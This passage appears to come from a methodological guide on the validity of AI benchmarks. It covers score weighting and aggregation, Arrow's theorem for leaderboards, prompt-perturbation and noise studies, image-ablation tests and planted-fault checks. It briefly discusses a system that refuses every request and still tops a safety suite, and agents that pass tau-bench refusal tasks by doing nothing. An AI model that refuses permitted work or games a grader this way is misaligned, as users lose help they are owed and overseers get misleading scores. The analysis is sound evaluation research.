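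The *geometric mean* multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which penalises a system for being weak on any of them. This puts X at a disadvantage because its scores are less even.

The rescaling rows assume that scores on the leaderboard range from 50 to 90 in the first domain and from 0 to 100 in the others. Stretching the first domain's range to 0–100 makes each point there worth two and a half times as much, so X takes the lead. Then someone submits a system that scores 0 in the first domain. The range there widens to 90 points, X's rescaled advantage shrinks, and Y leads again, although neither X nor Y has changed.

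In an additive score, the weights determine how large a gain in one domain is needed to offset a loss in another. With equal weights, a ten-point gain in any domain offsets a ten-point loss in any other, whether or not anyone would accept that trade-off. The OECD handbook illustrates this with the Technology Achievement Index, which rates countries on eight indicators. Its equal weights imply that a 2% rise in electricity consumption would make up for a 2% loss of patents. Builders who want weights to express importance rather than trade-offs need a rule that does not let strengths cancel weaknesses.

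### Changing all the choices together

Checking each choice separately can miss changes in ranking that appear only when choices are varied together. Suppose the builders of the three-domain suite are unsure whether the first domain's weight should be 0.33 or 0.45, and whether to use the ordinary or the geometric mean. X leads only with the higher weight and the ordinary mean. If the builders start from the lower weight and the geometric mean, changing either choice alone leaves Y in front, and they would wrongly conclude that Y's lead doesn't depend on these choices.

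Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed examining all the choices at once. In the handbook's version, the analyst lists the plausible options for each choice, picks one option per choice at random, calculates the ranking, and repeats this many times. This gives each system a range of ranks instead of a single rank.

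The analyst can then work out which choices are responsible for the spread. Let $R$ be a system's rank and $C_i$ one of the choices. The *first-order index* is

$$S_i=\frac{V\big(E(R\mid C_i)\big)}{V(R)}$$

where $E$ is an average and $V$ a variance. To calculate it, the analyst fixes choice *i* at one option and averages the rank over all the other choices, then does the same for each remaining option. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. It measures what the choice does on its own.

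The *total-effect index* also includes what the choice does in combination with others:

$$S_{Ti}=\frac{E\big(V(R\mid C_{\sim i})\big)}{V(R)}$$

Here $C_{\sim i}$ stands for all the choices except *i*, so the numerator is the average variance when only choice *i* varies. In the example with two weights and two averaging rules, each choice has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total-effect index of 2/3. The third of the variance that neither choice explains alone comes from their interaction.

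Combinations of choices also matter in real indices. The handbook applies the method to the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries, varying the scale, the averaging rule, the weighting method, the expert who supplied the weights (one of 20), and which indicator, if any, to leave out. Countries moved almost three places on average from their published ranks. The averaging rule alone accounted for about 25% of the variance in this average shift and leaving out an indicator for 15%, but the first-order indices of all five choices added up to only 50%, with the rest due to interactions between them. The choice of expert had a first-order index of 0.07 but a total effect of 0.40, so an analyst who varied only the expert would have thought the choice had little effect.

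South Korea's rank depended heavily on the averaging rule. With equal weights, it ranked 5th by the ordinary mean, 9th by a rule based on pairwise comparisons, and 16th by the geometric mean. It had many patents but very low figures for internet use and for royalties from abroad, and low figures pull the geometric mean down sharply. When the analysts kept the ordinary mean and varied only the other choices, the ranking changed much less. A suite's builders may therefore gain more from agreeing on whether strengths should make up for weaknesses than from refining the weights.

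These indices depend on the options the analyst enters. Adding an implausible option can make a sound ranking look fragile, and leaving out a plausible one can hide real fragility. COINr's *Chapter 14 Sensitivity analysis*, part of the manual for a software package that builds such indices, recommends varying the assumptions that have plausible alternatives, since nobody can cover every source of uncertainty. The analyst should choose the options before seeing which system each one favours.

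### A task's weight and its influence

A task can have a large weight and still hardly affect the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured each component's influence with the same first-order index, here the average fall in the variance of the total if that component were held fixed. If the component's relationship with the total is linear, the index equals the square of their correlation.

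They imagine a dean who gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications vary much more than the other two, they will largely decide the ranking. Rescaling all three to the same variance fixes this, but correlations can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other but not with publications, they each have an influence of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications.

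Something similar would happen in the safety suite imagined earlier, where the three refusal tests correlate with each other at 0.7 and the bias and privacy tests don't correlate with any other test. With equal weights on standardised scores, each refusal test has an influence of 0.63, while the bias and privacy tests have 0.11 each. Privacy would have a fifth of the weight in the suite's description, but a developer who wanted to climb the ranking would gain more by working on refusal. Unlike the dean's publications, tests that nearly every system passes have little influence, because they add about the same amount to every total.

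Paruolo and colleagues found such gaps in real indices. In a 2008 ranking of universities by *Times Higher Education*, the teacher-to-student ratio had a declared weight of 0.20 but only 0.09 of the total influence. Changing the weights may not close the gap, because in most of the cases they studied, no set of non-negative weights would have produced the declared importance.

Low influence is not always a fault. If every system protects private data perfectly, the privacy test will have no influence on the ranking, but the suite should probably keep it in case a later system fails. The calculation is most useful for checking a builder's claims about the weights, and anyone with the task scores can do it.

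### Ten equal parts of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent example of weights set by judgement. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each 10% of the score "to prioritize breadth". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

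The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests on a century of factor analysis. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight the results. Evidence for the theory therefore supports the list of domains, at least for people, but not the equal weights of 10%.

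Re-scoring shows which conclusions depend on that figure. The table gives each system's points out of 10 in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
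| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The totals, however, depend on the weights. GPT-5 scores 57% with equal weights. It would score 46% if long-term memory storage counted for 28% and every other domain for 8%, and 79% if mathematics and literacy counted for 30% each and the other eight domains for 5% each. Reading 57% as a measure of how far the field had come towards AGI therefore requires accepting the equal weights.

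With any weights above zero, a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain. The weights affect the scores of systems that fall short, and can affect how two systems with different strengths rank.

The averaging rule has also drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that 90% on speed with 0% on memory storage earns the same nine points as 90% on knowledge with 0% on speed, although a system that cannot retain anything new seems to lack something essential. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects more generally that an ordinary average lets exceptional strength in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. The geometric mean would prevent this, but both systems scored 0 for memory storage, so both would have a total of 0 and the large difference between them would disappear. The table of ten scores shows both the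 zeros and the difference between the systems.

### What happens when tasks disagree

Some suites avoid the problem of scales by using only how systems rank on each task, so nobody has to decide how many points of accuracy in law equal one point in chemistry. HELM's main leaderboards, for example, have ranked language models by *mean win rate*, which is how often a model beats another on a task.

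Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that this creates a different problem. They treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, and apply a theorem that the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections in 1950. Suppose a suite has at least three tasks and three models. Arrow's theorem implies that no rule for turning the tasks' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

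- It works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- No single task always decides the overall order.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models are present.

Mean win rate breaks the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models take nine tasks, and then a fourth model, D, joins.

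| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5–7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8–9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B each have ten wins and C has seven. Zhang and Hardt divide the wins by the number of models times the number of tasks, so the win rates are 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27. After D joins, they are 16/36 for A, 19/36 for B and 9/36 for C (the paper misprints the first as 17/36). B now leads A, although the original three models are still in the same order on every task. B gains more than A because it beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six.

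Including a weak candidate can reverse the order of the others. In an example from the OECD handbook, a rule equivalent to mean win rate gives four countries 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. When the last-placed country is removed, the other three score 6, 7 and 8 respectively, so the country that was first is now last.

The theorem does not say how often such things happen in practice, and it does not cover suites that average numerical scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore defined two quantities that they could calculate for both kinds. *Diversity* is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

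$$W=1-\frac{12\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

where *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of models, $r_i$ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks over all the tasks, and $\bar r$ is the average of those sums. It is 0 if every task ranks the models identically, and close to 1 if the rankings look random. For the original three models in the example it is 0.96.

*Sensitivity* is the largest change in the overall ranking that they could produce by changes they consider irrelevant. For a suite based on win rates, they took the top 20% of models and looked for the selection of weaker models that would disturb their order most. For a suite based on average scores, they imagined replacing some of a task's answer key with random answers. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the key for task *j* remains intact, model *i*'s score changes from $s_{ij}$ to

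$$\alpha_j s_{ij}+(1-\alpha_j)p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the score that any model would get on the random part. The second term is the same for every model, so it cannot affect the ranking. The noise simply multiplies the weight of task *j* by $\alpha_j$.

Zhang and Hardt applied these measures to 18 suites, seven based on average scores and eleven on win rates. The more diverse suites were more sensitive. Diversity and sensitivity correlated at 0.96 for average scores and 0.61 for win rates when the change in a ranking was measured by the share of pairs that swap places. The correlations were 0.77 and 0.50 when it was measured by the furthest that any one model moves. They also plotted artificial suites, with tasks that were either identical or random, and fitted their trend lines to all the points. If the correlations also include the artificial suites, the relationship among real suites is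 probably weaker.

Part of the trade-off follows from the definitions. If every task ranks the models in the same order, no weights can change that order, so a suite made of one task copied 100 times is perfectly stable. The results for existing suites are more informative. On OpenLLM, which averages six varied tasks, re-weighting could reverse the order of 54% of the pairs among the top 100 models.

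That figure allows extreme changes, since a task could keep 1% of its weight or less. A builder with good reasons for the weights need not accept such changes as irrelevant. But 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM could still switch order even when every task kept at least half its weight, so that no task counted more than twice as much as another. Few builders could defend their weights more precisely than that. In a separate measurement, one model could move about 45 places.

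These are also worst cases, from a computer search for the most disruptive changes. A leaderboard may be much steadier under ordinary additions. Some win-rate figures also sound more dramatic than they are. In one set of image-generator tests, the largest possible move was half the length of the ranking, but that ranking covered only the top 20% of 26 models, or about five, so the model moved two places.

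### When a stable ranking is possible

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but a real suite may never produce the sets that cause problems. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that make a stable ranking possible. They used HELM's results for 23 language models on MMLU's 57 subjects. They treated metrics instead of tasks as the voters, so on each subject they combined rankings for accuracy, speed and output length.

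At first, averaging the ranks of the 15 most accurate models on each subject and then adding one more model made at least two of the original 15 switch places in 44 of the 57 subjects. On world history, adding Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, although Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15. However, a subject counted if even one of the 105 pairs among the original models switched places, so the figure of 44 does not mean that most of the order was unstable.

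An alternative is *pairwise majority*, which ranks one model above another if more metrics favour it. Other models cannot affect this comparison, but the comparisons can form a cycle. In the subject of formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length, so no ranking agrees with all three results. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of six metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

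Circles cannot arise if the rankings are *single-peaked* and the number of metrics is odd. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. For instance, if the line runs from small models to large ones, a speed metric may rank a model at the small end highest, and an accuracy metric may rank one near the large end highest. Gordienko and colleagues describe two other patterns that prevent circles. In one, every group of models can be split into two parts so that each metric places one part entirely above or entirely below the other. In the other, any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently.

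Single-peakedness held on all 57 subjects in 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested. It held in 411 of the 415 combinations where every metric was a version of accuracy, but in only a third of those where at least one metric measured speed or length. The near-perfect result for accuracy is unsurprising, because the accuracy metrics differed mainly in how strictly they matched an answer to the key. A suite that copies one task many times would be similarly stable.

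The pattern also became rarer as the number of models grew. With three metrics, the rankings on a single subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for sets of three models, but 23% for a set of nine. Most public leaderboards have far more than nine models, so their builders can't assume they will find it.

A coherent ranking may exist even when the results fit none of these patterns. On OpenML, a collection of datasets for testing conventional machine-learning methods, only four of 80 datasets fitted any of the three patterns, but pairwise majority gave a complete ranking on 40. On another 21, one method beat all the others, although some of the methods below it beat one another in a circle. When there is no such winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Someone choosing a system can then pick from this shortlist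 according to what matters most for the job.

They also checked how much the results depended on the particular questions by repeatedly drawing new sets of the same size from the original questions, with some repeated and others left out. Where the original comparisons gave a complete ranking, the winner stayed the same in 87% of the new sets and the whole order in 76%. This check can be run on any suite with published item-level results, and it often justifies naming a winner when the rest of the order is too uncertain to publish.

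The builders of a safety suite could use the same procedure, treating each task as a voter. But pairwise majority ignores the size of each difference, so a system that does slightly better than its rival on three tasks and disastrously worse on two would still win. For safety, requiring a minimum standard on every task may be better than any ranking.

### Stable rankings of the wrong thing

A system that refuses every request, even for recipes, is useless, but it gets full marks on a safety suite that contains only harmful requests. Changing the weights, changing the averaging rule or adding more systems cannot put another system above it.

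Re-scoring cannot reveal this fault because every version of the calculation uses the same answers to the same tasks. For the same reason, it cannot show whether a different prompt or grader would have changed the scores. Finding that out takes an experiment. The OECD handbook reports that removing two of the eight indicators from the Technology Achievement Index left the ranks of 18 of the 23 countries unchanged, but it acknowledges that this kind of analysis cannot determine whether the index captures technological achievement.

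They also suggest dropping two indicators, telephones and electricity, because these make so little difference. That is reasonable if the only aim is to reproduce the ranking with less data. But dropping them from a formative measure would change the definition of what is measured, and the next set of countries might differ on those two indicators.

An unstable ranking is easier to interpret, because it shows that the published order depends on a choice that someone has to justify. The tasks may still be excellent, and X and Y may each have strengths, but further analysis of their scores will not settle whether the first domain deserves more than 40% of the weight. The builders can publish the three scores along with that threshold, so that a hospital or a regulator can apply its own priorities.

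## Evidence from experiments: altered prompts, trivial baselines and planted faults

An experimenter can change the prompts, the questions or the systems and collect new answers instead of re-scoring old ones. This works even without a model of the construct, provided people can agree beforehand how the score should respond. Adding stray spaces to a mathematics problem should not change a reasoning score. Hiding the photographs in a vision test should reduce the score to the level of guessing. A check for faulty questions should find wrong answers deliberately placed in the answer key.

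### Changes that should not matter

Early language models were very sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with the worst phrasing of its prompt than with the best. In 2024, researchers at Apple turned GSM8K problems into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, so they could swap the names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions of the same problems and fell when the numbers changed.

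More recent systems still react to such changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, altering the questions without changing the correct answers. The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for three of the systems under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
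|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other damage to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

When one kind of change includes several versions, picking the worst exaggerates the typical effect. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be steadier in normal use.

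A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, but a case counts even if only one of the 15 pairs switched places. When Romanou and colleagues split words or added spaces around punctuation, without giving the models worked examples, the new order still correlated at about 0.9 with the old one. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or new lines lowered the correlation to about 0.65.

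Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the grading method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models the same questions under twelve phrasings of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when graded by a conventional method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. When another language model read the written answers and compared them with the key, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across phrasings fell from 28 points to half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different phrasings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

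Better grading did not remove the problem everywhere. On GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, the same correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Good grading also does not require a language model, since a rule-based grader that recognises equivalent expressions already gave a correlation of 0.96 on MATH.

Individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable. People checked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and for 27% of the questions at least one of the twelve phrasings changed whether the answer was right. For GPQA Diamond, the share was 48%. Such changes largely cancel out in a total score, but they add noise to any analysis of single items.

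### Separating wording from chance

A difference in scores between two prompts means little until the experimenter knows how much scores vary across identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve set-ups ten times each on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not make the results repeatable. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues' calculations imply that it takes about nine runs to detect a real gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one point.

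Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a system's results into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=\mathrm{Var}_x\big(E[A\mid x]\big)+E_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A\mid x]\big)$$

Here $A$ is the result on a question $x$. The first term is variation between easy and hard questions, and the second is variation between repeated answers to the same question. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the second. Suppose one system gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each system always gives the same answer to a given question, another hundred questions from the same source could easily reverse their order, because each count has a standard error of about 5.

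Comparing two systems question by question makes smaller differences detectable, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two separate averages must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Matching the questions and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between two and four points.

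Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the calculation to prompts and graders. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{M}$$

with *N* items, *V* wordings of the prompt and *M* graders. The full version adds terms for combinations, such as a grader that is unusually harsh on certain items. To estimate the components, the experimenter runs a small pilot study that tries every wording with every grader on the same items.

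Adding questions reduces sampling error but not the error from the choice of wording. Suppose a system scores 80% on 1,000 questions and changing the wording typically moves the average by 2 points. The sampling error is 1.3 points, so the true standard error with one wording is 2.4 points. Quadrupling the number of questions lowers it to 2.1, while using four wordings of the original questions lowers it to 1.6. A published margin of error that allows only for the choice of questions is therefore too narrow, and by a larger amount as the suite grows.

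The largest source of variance depends on the benchmark. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has no answer key. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses from four systems. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular items and prompts accounted for another 29%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, but would cost nine times as much. Three judges are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but the judges' total share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out.

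The choice of grader matters much less when the questions have an answer key. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, no model's average accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

Prompt wording can change many answers on MMLU and hardly affect the total score, so two findings that seem to conflict can both be right. Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance to prompts, while Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half. Messing's figure concerns the average score, in which changes on single questions largely cancel out, and Romanou and colleagues' figure concerns single answers. Messing also used four prompts that kept the answer format the same, whereas Romanou and colleagues included typos and padding. They ran each version only once, so their figure also includes the variation between identical runs.

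### Who decides that a change is irrelevant

Romanou and colleagues count a change as irrelevant if the answer in the key remains correct and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions by this rule and rejected five, for example because the software had broken up the phrase "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample and mostly agreed with GPT-5.

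This rule doesn't settle how to interpret a drop in score. In the main experiments, the software gave each word a 50% chance of a typo. The typos don't change the correct answer, but they add the task of working out what the question means. The drop in score is relevant evidence if the claim is that a chatbot can help members of the public, who make typos, but it is measurement error if the claim is about knowledge of chemistry.

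Messing more strictly requires different wordings to keep the same task, answer format, scoring method and amount of reasoning. By that standard, switching from lettered to numbered options creates a different test. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem can also make it harder. Even changes that look harmless may introduce errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes inserting city names as irrelevant wrong options, but the cities were correct answers in questions that asked which option did *not* fit a description.

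Anyone who makes a claim about a score should therefore say in advance which changes the claim should hold under, and someone should read a sample of the altered questions before interpreting the results.

If changing a feature of the prompt does not change the score, the score probably doesn't depend on that feature, assuming enough runs to detect an effect. This is little evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to, since a system that has memorised the answers may still give them when the prompt contains a few extra spaces. The experimenter also has to check that the change reached the system. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports a bug in which one program changed the format of the questions and another ignored the changes when it built the prompts. For two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, every "altered" prompt was identical to the original, so a finding of "no effect" would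 have been no evidence that the scores were unaffected by format.

### Scores for doing nothing

An agent that does nothing should fail a test of useful work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025) ran such an agent on τ-bench, which tests whether AI agents can handle customers' requests using a company's database. The do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

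In 38% of the airline tasks, the agent should turn down the request, such as one to change a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counts these tasks as successes if the database stays the same, so an agent that does nothing passes them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passed only 5 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks.

Removing these tasks would be a mistake, because an agent that agreed to every request would then get full marks. But the grader gives the same score to an agent that looked up the fare rules and refused as to one that ignored the customer. Builders could require the agent to state its reason for refusing, or they could report scores on these tasks separately.

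They can also rescale the scores so that doing nothing earns zero, as *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) does for its own tasks:

$$R=\frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

where *s* is the system's score, *b* is the score of the trivial baseline and *a* is the highest possible score. On this scale the GPT-4o agent's 35% becomes −5%. That corrects the starting point, but it still does not show which refusals an agent earned by reading the rules.

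Zhu and colleagues also checked ten widely used agent benchmarks against a list of good practices. Seven had problems with their tasks that let an agent pass without the skill being tested or fail despite having it. Seven had problems with how they judged success, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The effect of these faults on scores varied greatly. On WebArena, they raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

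The checklist also recommends the opposite control, an automatic solver that has the solution and should pass every task. Running one would probably have caught a fault in OSWorld, a test of computer use, where 13 of the 46 tasks in one section had stopped working because websites had changed.

Newer benchmarks can avoid rewarding agents that do nothing. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, an agent that gave one uninformative reply and stopped passed none of 397 tasks. Other trivial strategies, such as giving the same plausible answer every time, still need their own baselines.

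### Questions without the picture

For questions that combine text and images, the equivalent test removes part of the input. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four versions of each multiple-choice question: the complete question, the image with the answer options, the text with the options, and the options alone. If a model scores above chance on the last version, its advantage must come from the options or from having seen the question before.

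Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks of visual understanding and tested four leading systems, which kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. Lucky guesses account for part of this. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so a system that scores 75% with the images could keep two-thirds of that score by guessing at random.

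Luck is only part of the explanation, however. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 44% without them, while guessing would give about 20%. Without the images, it kept more than half of its advantage over guessing, and that remaining advantage is evidence of something other than the ability to read a microscope image.

The exact instructions affect the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the images were missing and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they left the images out without comment. Benchmark builders often use the prompt that asks for a guess to find questions a system can answer without the images, so they may miss some of those questions.

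Deleting the questions that systems can answer without the image creates a new bias. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three systems had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. But this filter would remove 58% of the questions from even a perfect benchmark with four options per question, because at least one of three independent guessers would be right that often. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than guessing. The filter had probably kept the questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the reduced sets only to compare the systems that took part in the filtering.

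Repeating the test is a better way to separate shortcuts from luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 at least once in three attempts, but only four all three times. If it had been guessing at random on yes-or-no questions, it would have passed about ten of the 67 every time, so luck is enough to explain the result.

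A low score without images doesn't prove that a benchmark has no shortcuts, because future systems may learn them. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a small text-only model on the text and answers of four parts, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. Before training, the model scored about 25 on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which is the level of guessing on MMStar. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. One of the regularities a model can learn from VSI-Bench is that the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2".

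MMMU, which covers college subjects, showed the reverse. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, but training the small model on the text hardly helped. GPT-4o was probably using knowledge it already had. Whether that is a fault depends on whether people take MMMU to test academic knowledge or vision.

### Systems with a known difference

A *known-groups test* runs the suite on systems that differ in the relevant skill for a reason known independently of the suite. The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues happens to contain one. They tested Qwen3-32B, a general language model, and DeepSWE-Preview, the same model with extra training in software work. If SWE-bench Verified measures skill at software work, DeepSWE-Preview should score higher.

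With the developers' recommended temperatures, DeepSWE outscored the untrained version by 34.4% to 23.9%. At temperature zero, with the same software for using tools, it scored lower, at 19.2% to 22.3%, a gap too large to be chance over ten runs each. With different software, again at temperature zero, DeepSWE led by 20.4% to 16.4%. The benchmark can detect the training, but an evaluator who tested both models at temperature zero to make the comparison fair could have concluded that the training did harm.

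Even a result in the right direction is limited evidence, because systems rarely differ in only one respect. For example, training on software tasks may also make a model more persistent or better at following instructions. If two groups score the same, the suite may be insensitive or the training may have failed. The experimenter therefore needs evidence from outside the suite about how the groups differ.

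The most informative groups to test are those that certainly lack the skill. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions it had not been trained on, it beat all the leading systems that were given the images, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model had no access to the images, a high score on ReXVQA does not show that a system can read an X-ray, although the radiologists may still have relied on the images for their answers.

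Groups of prompts can serve the same purpose. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) tests a way of rating how far people are justified in relying on a model's advice, using 40 prompts that experts had sorted into four levels. Ratings rose with the experts' levels for five of the six models tested, but Claude Haiku 4.5 exactly matched the experts' level on only 15 of the 40 prompts. A known-groups test like this can support the order of the scores without showing that their values are correct.

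### Planted faults

Experimenters can also test the diagnostics by planting errors. Suppose a suite has 400 questions with stored answers from 80 systems. The experimenter picks 20 questions at random, replaces the correct option in the key with a wrong one, marks the stored answers again, and lists the 50 questions with the lowest item-total correlations. If 15 of the 20 altered questions are on the list, the check has caught 75% of the planted errors. Some of the other 35 questions on the list may also be faulty, because the suite may have had errors before the experiment.

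The same method works on graders. *The Double Measurement Confound* describes corrupting one of the agent's database changes in a successful τ-bench run. The score correctly fell from 1 to 0.

A planted-fault test needs untouched controls. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studied a system that checks AI-written database queries and holds back answers it considers doubtful. The study planted 60 errors of each of eight kinds in correct answers. Checks based on fixed rules caught every error of their kind, and checks that relied on a language model's judgement caught 70–90%. But the system had held back more than a third of the same answers when they were still correct, so the raw figures exaggerate what the checks achieved.

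The experimenters also have to know exactly what they planted. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), language models had to find a single planted violation in the records of a financial agent. The violations they missed more often were in records that contained a second real defect, which the answer key did not list. At first, these misses looked like a preference for a different reading of the records.

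Planted faults can also show how much an auditor gains by combining checks. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested several detectors on artificial scientific datasets in which 15% of the records were wrong. Comparing reports of the same quantity caught 58% of the errors with almost no false alarms. Combining all the detectors caught 81%, and 85% of the records they flagged were wrong. That study concerns materials data, but the same design would work for an AI suite.

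Real faults are usually harder to find than planted ones. The checks on database queries held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the AI had produced by itself. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks*, the warning signals flagged two to four of the nine questions that experts had marked as flawed in a sample from MMLU, though nine questions are too few to give a reliable rate.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, suggests one reason. It tested an automatic method that trains a model on the existing labels and flags those to which the model assigns a low probability. The method found only 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels that human reviewers found. Many of the wrong labels followed a consistent pattern, which the model learned, so the method did not flag them. Randomly planted errors have no such pattern, so planting copies of faults that experts have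 already confirmed, such as the rejected decimals in GSM8K, would give a more realistic estimate of what a diagnostic misses.

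## Evidence from outside the suite: human judgement and results in use

Hiding photographs or planting errors shows how a score responds to changes in the test, but not whether systems with higher scores do better work when people use them. To find that out, evaluators have to compare the scores with a *criterion*, an outcome outside the suite that the scores ought to predict. If a coding suite measures useful programming skill, for example, real projects should accept more of the code from systems that score higher.

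*Criterion validity* is how well the scores agree with an outcome outside the suite. It is *concurrent* if researchers collect the scores and the outcome at about the same time, and *predictive* if the outcome comes later. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, uses "predictive validity" more narrowly, for how well a ranking of AI agents on one set of tasks matches their ranking on unfamiliar tasks. The unfamiliar tasks are still tests, so a match does not show that the ranking predicts results in use.

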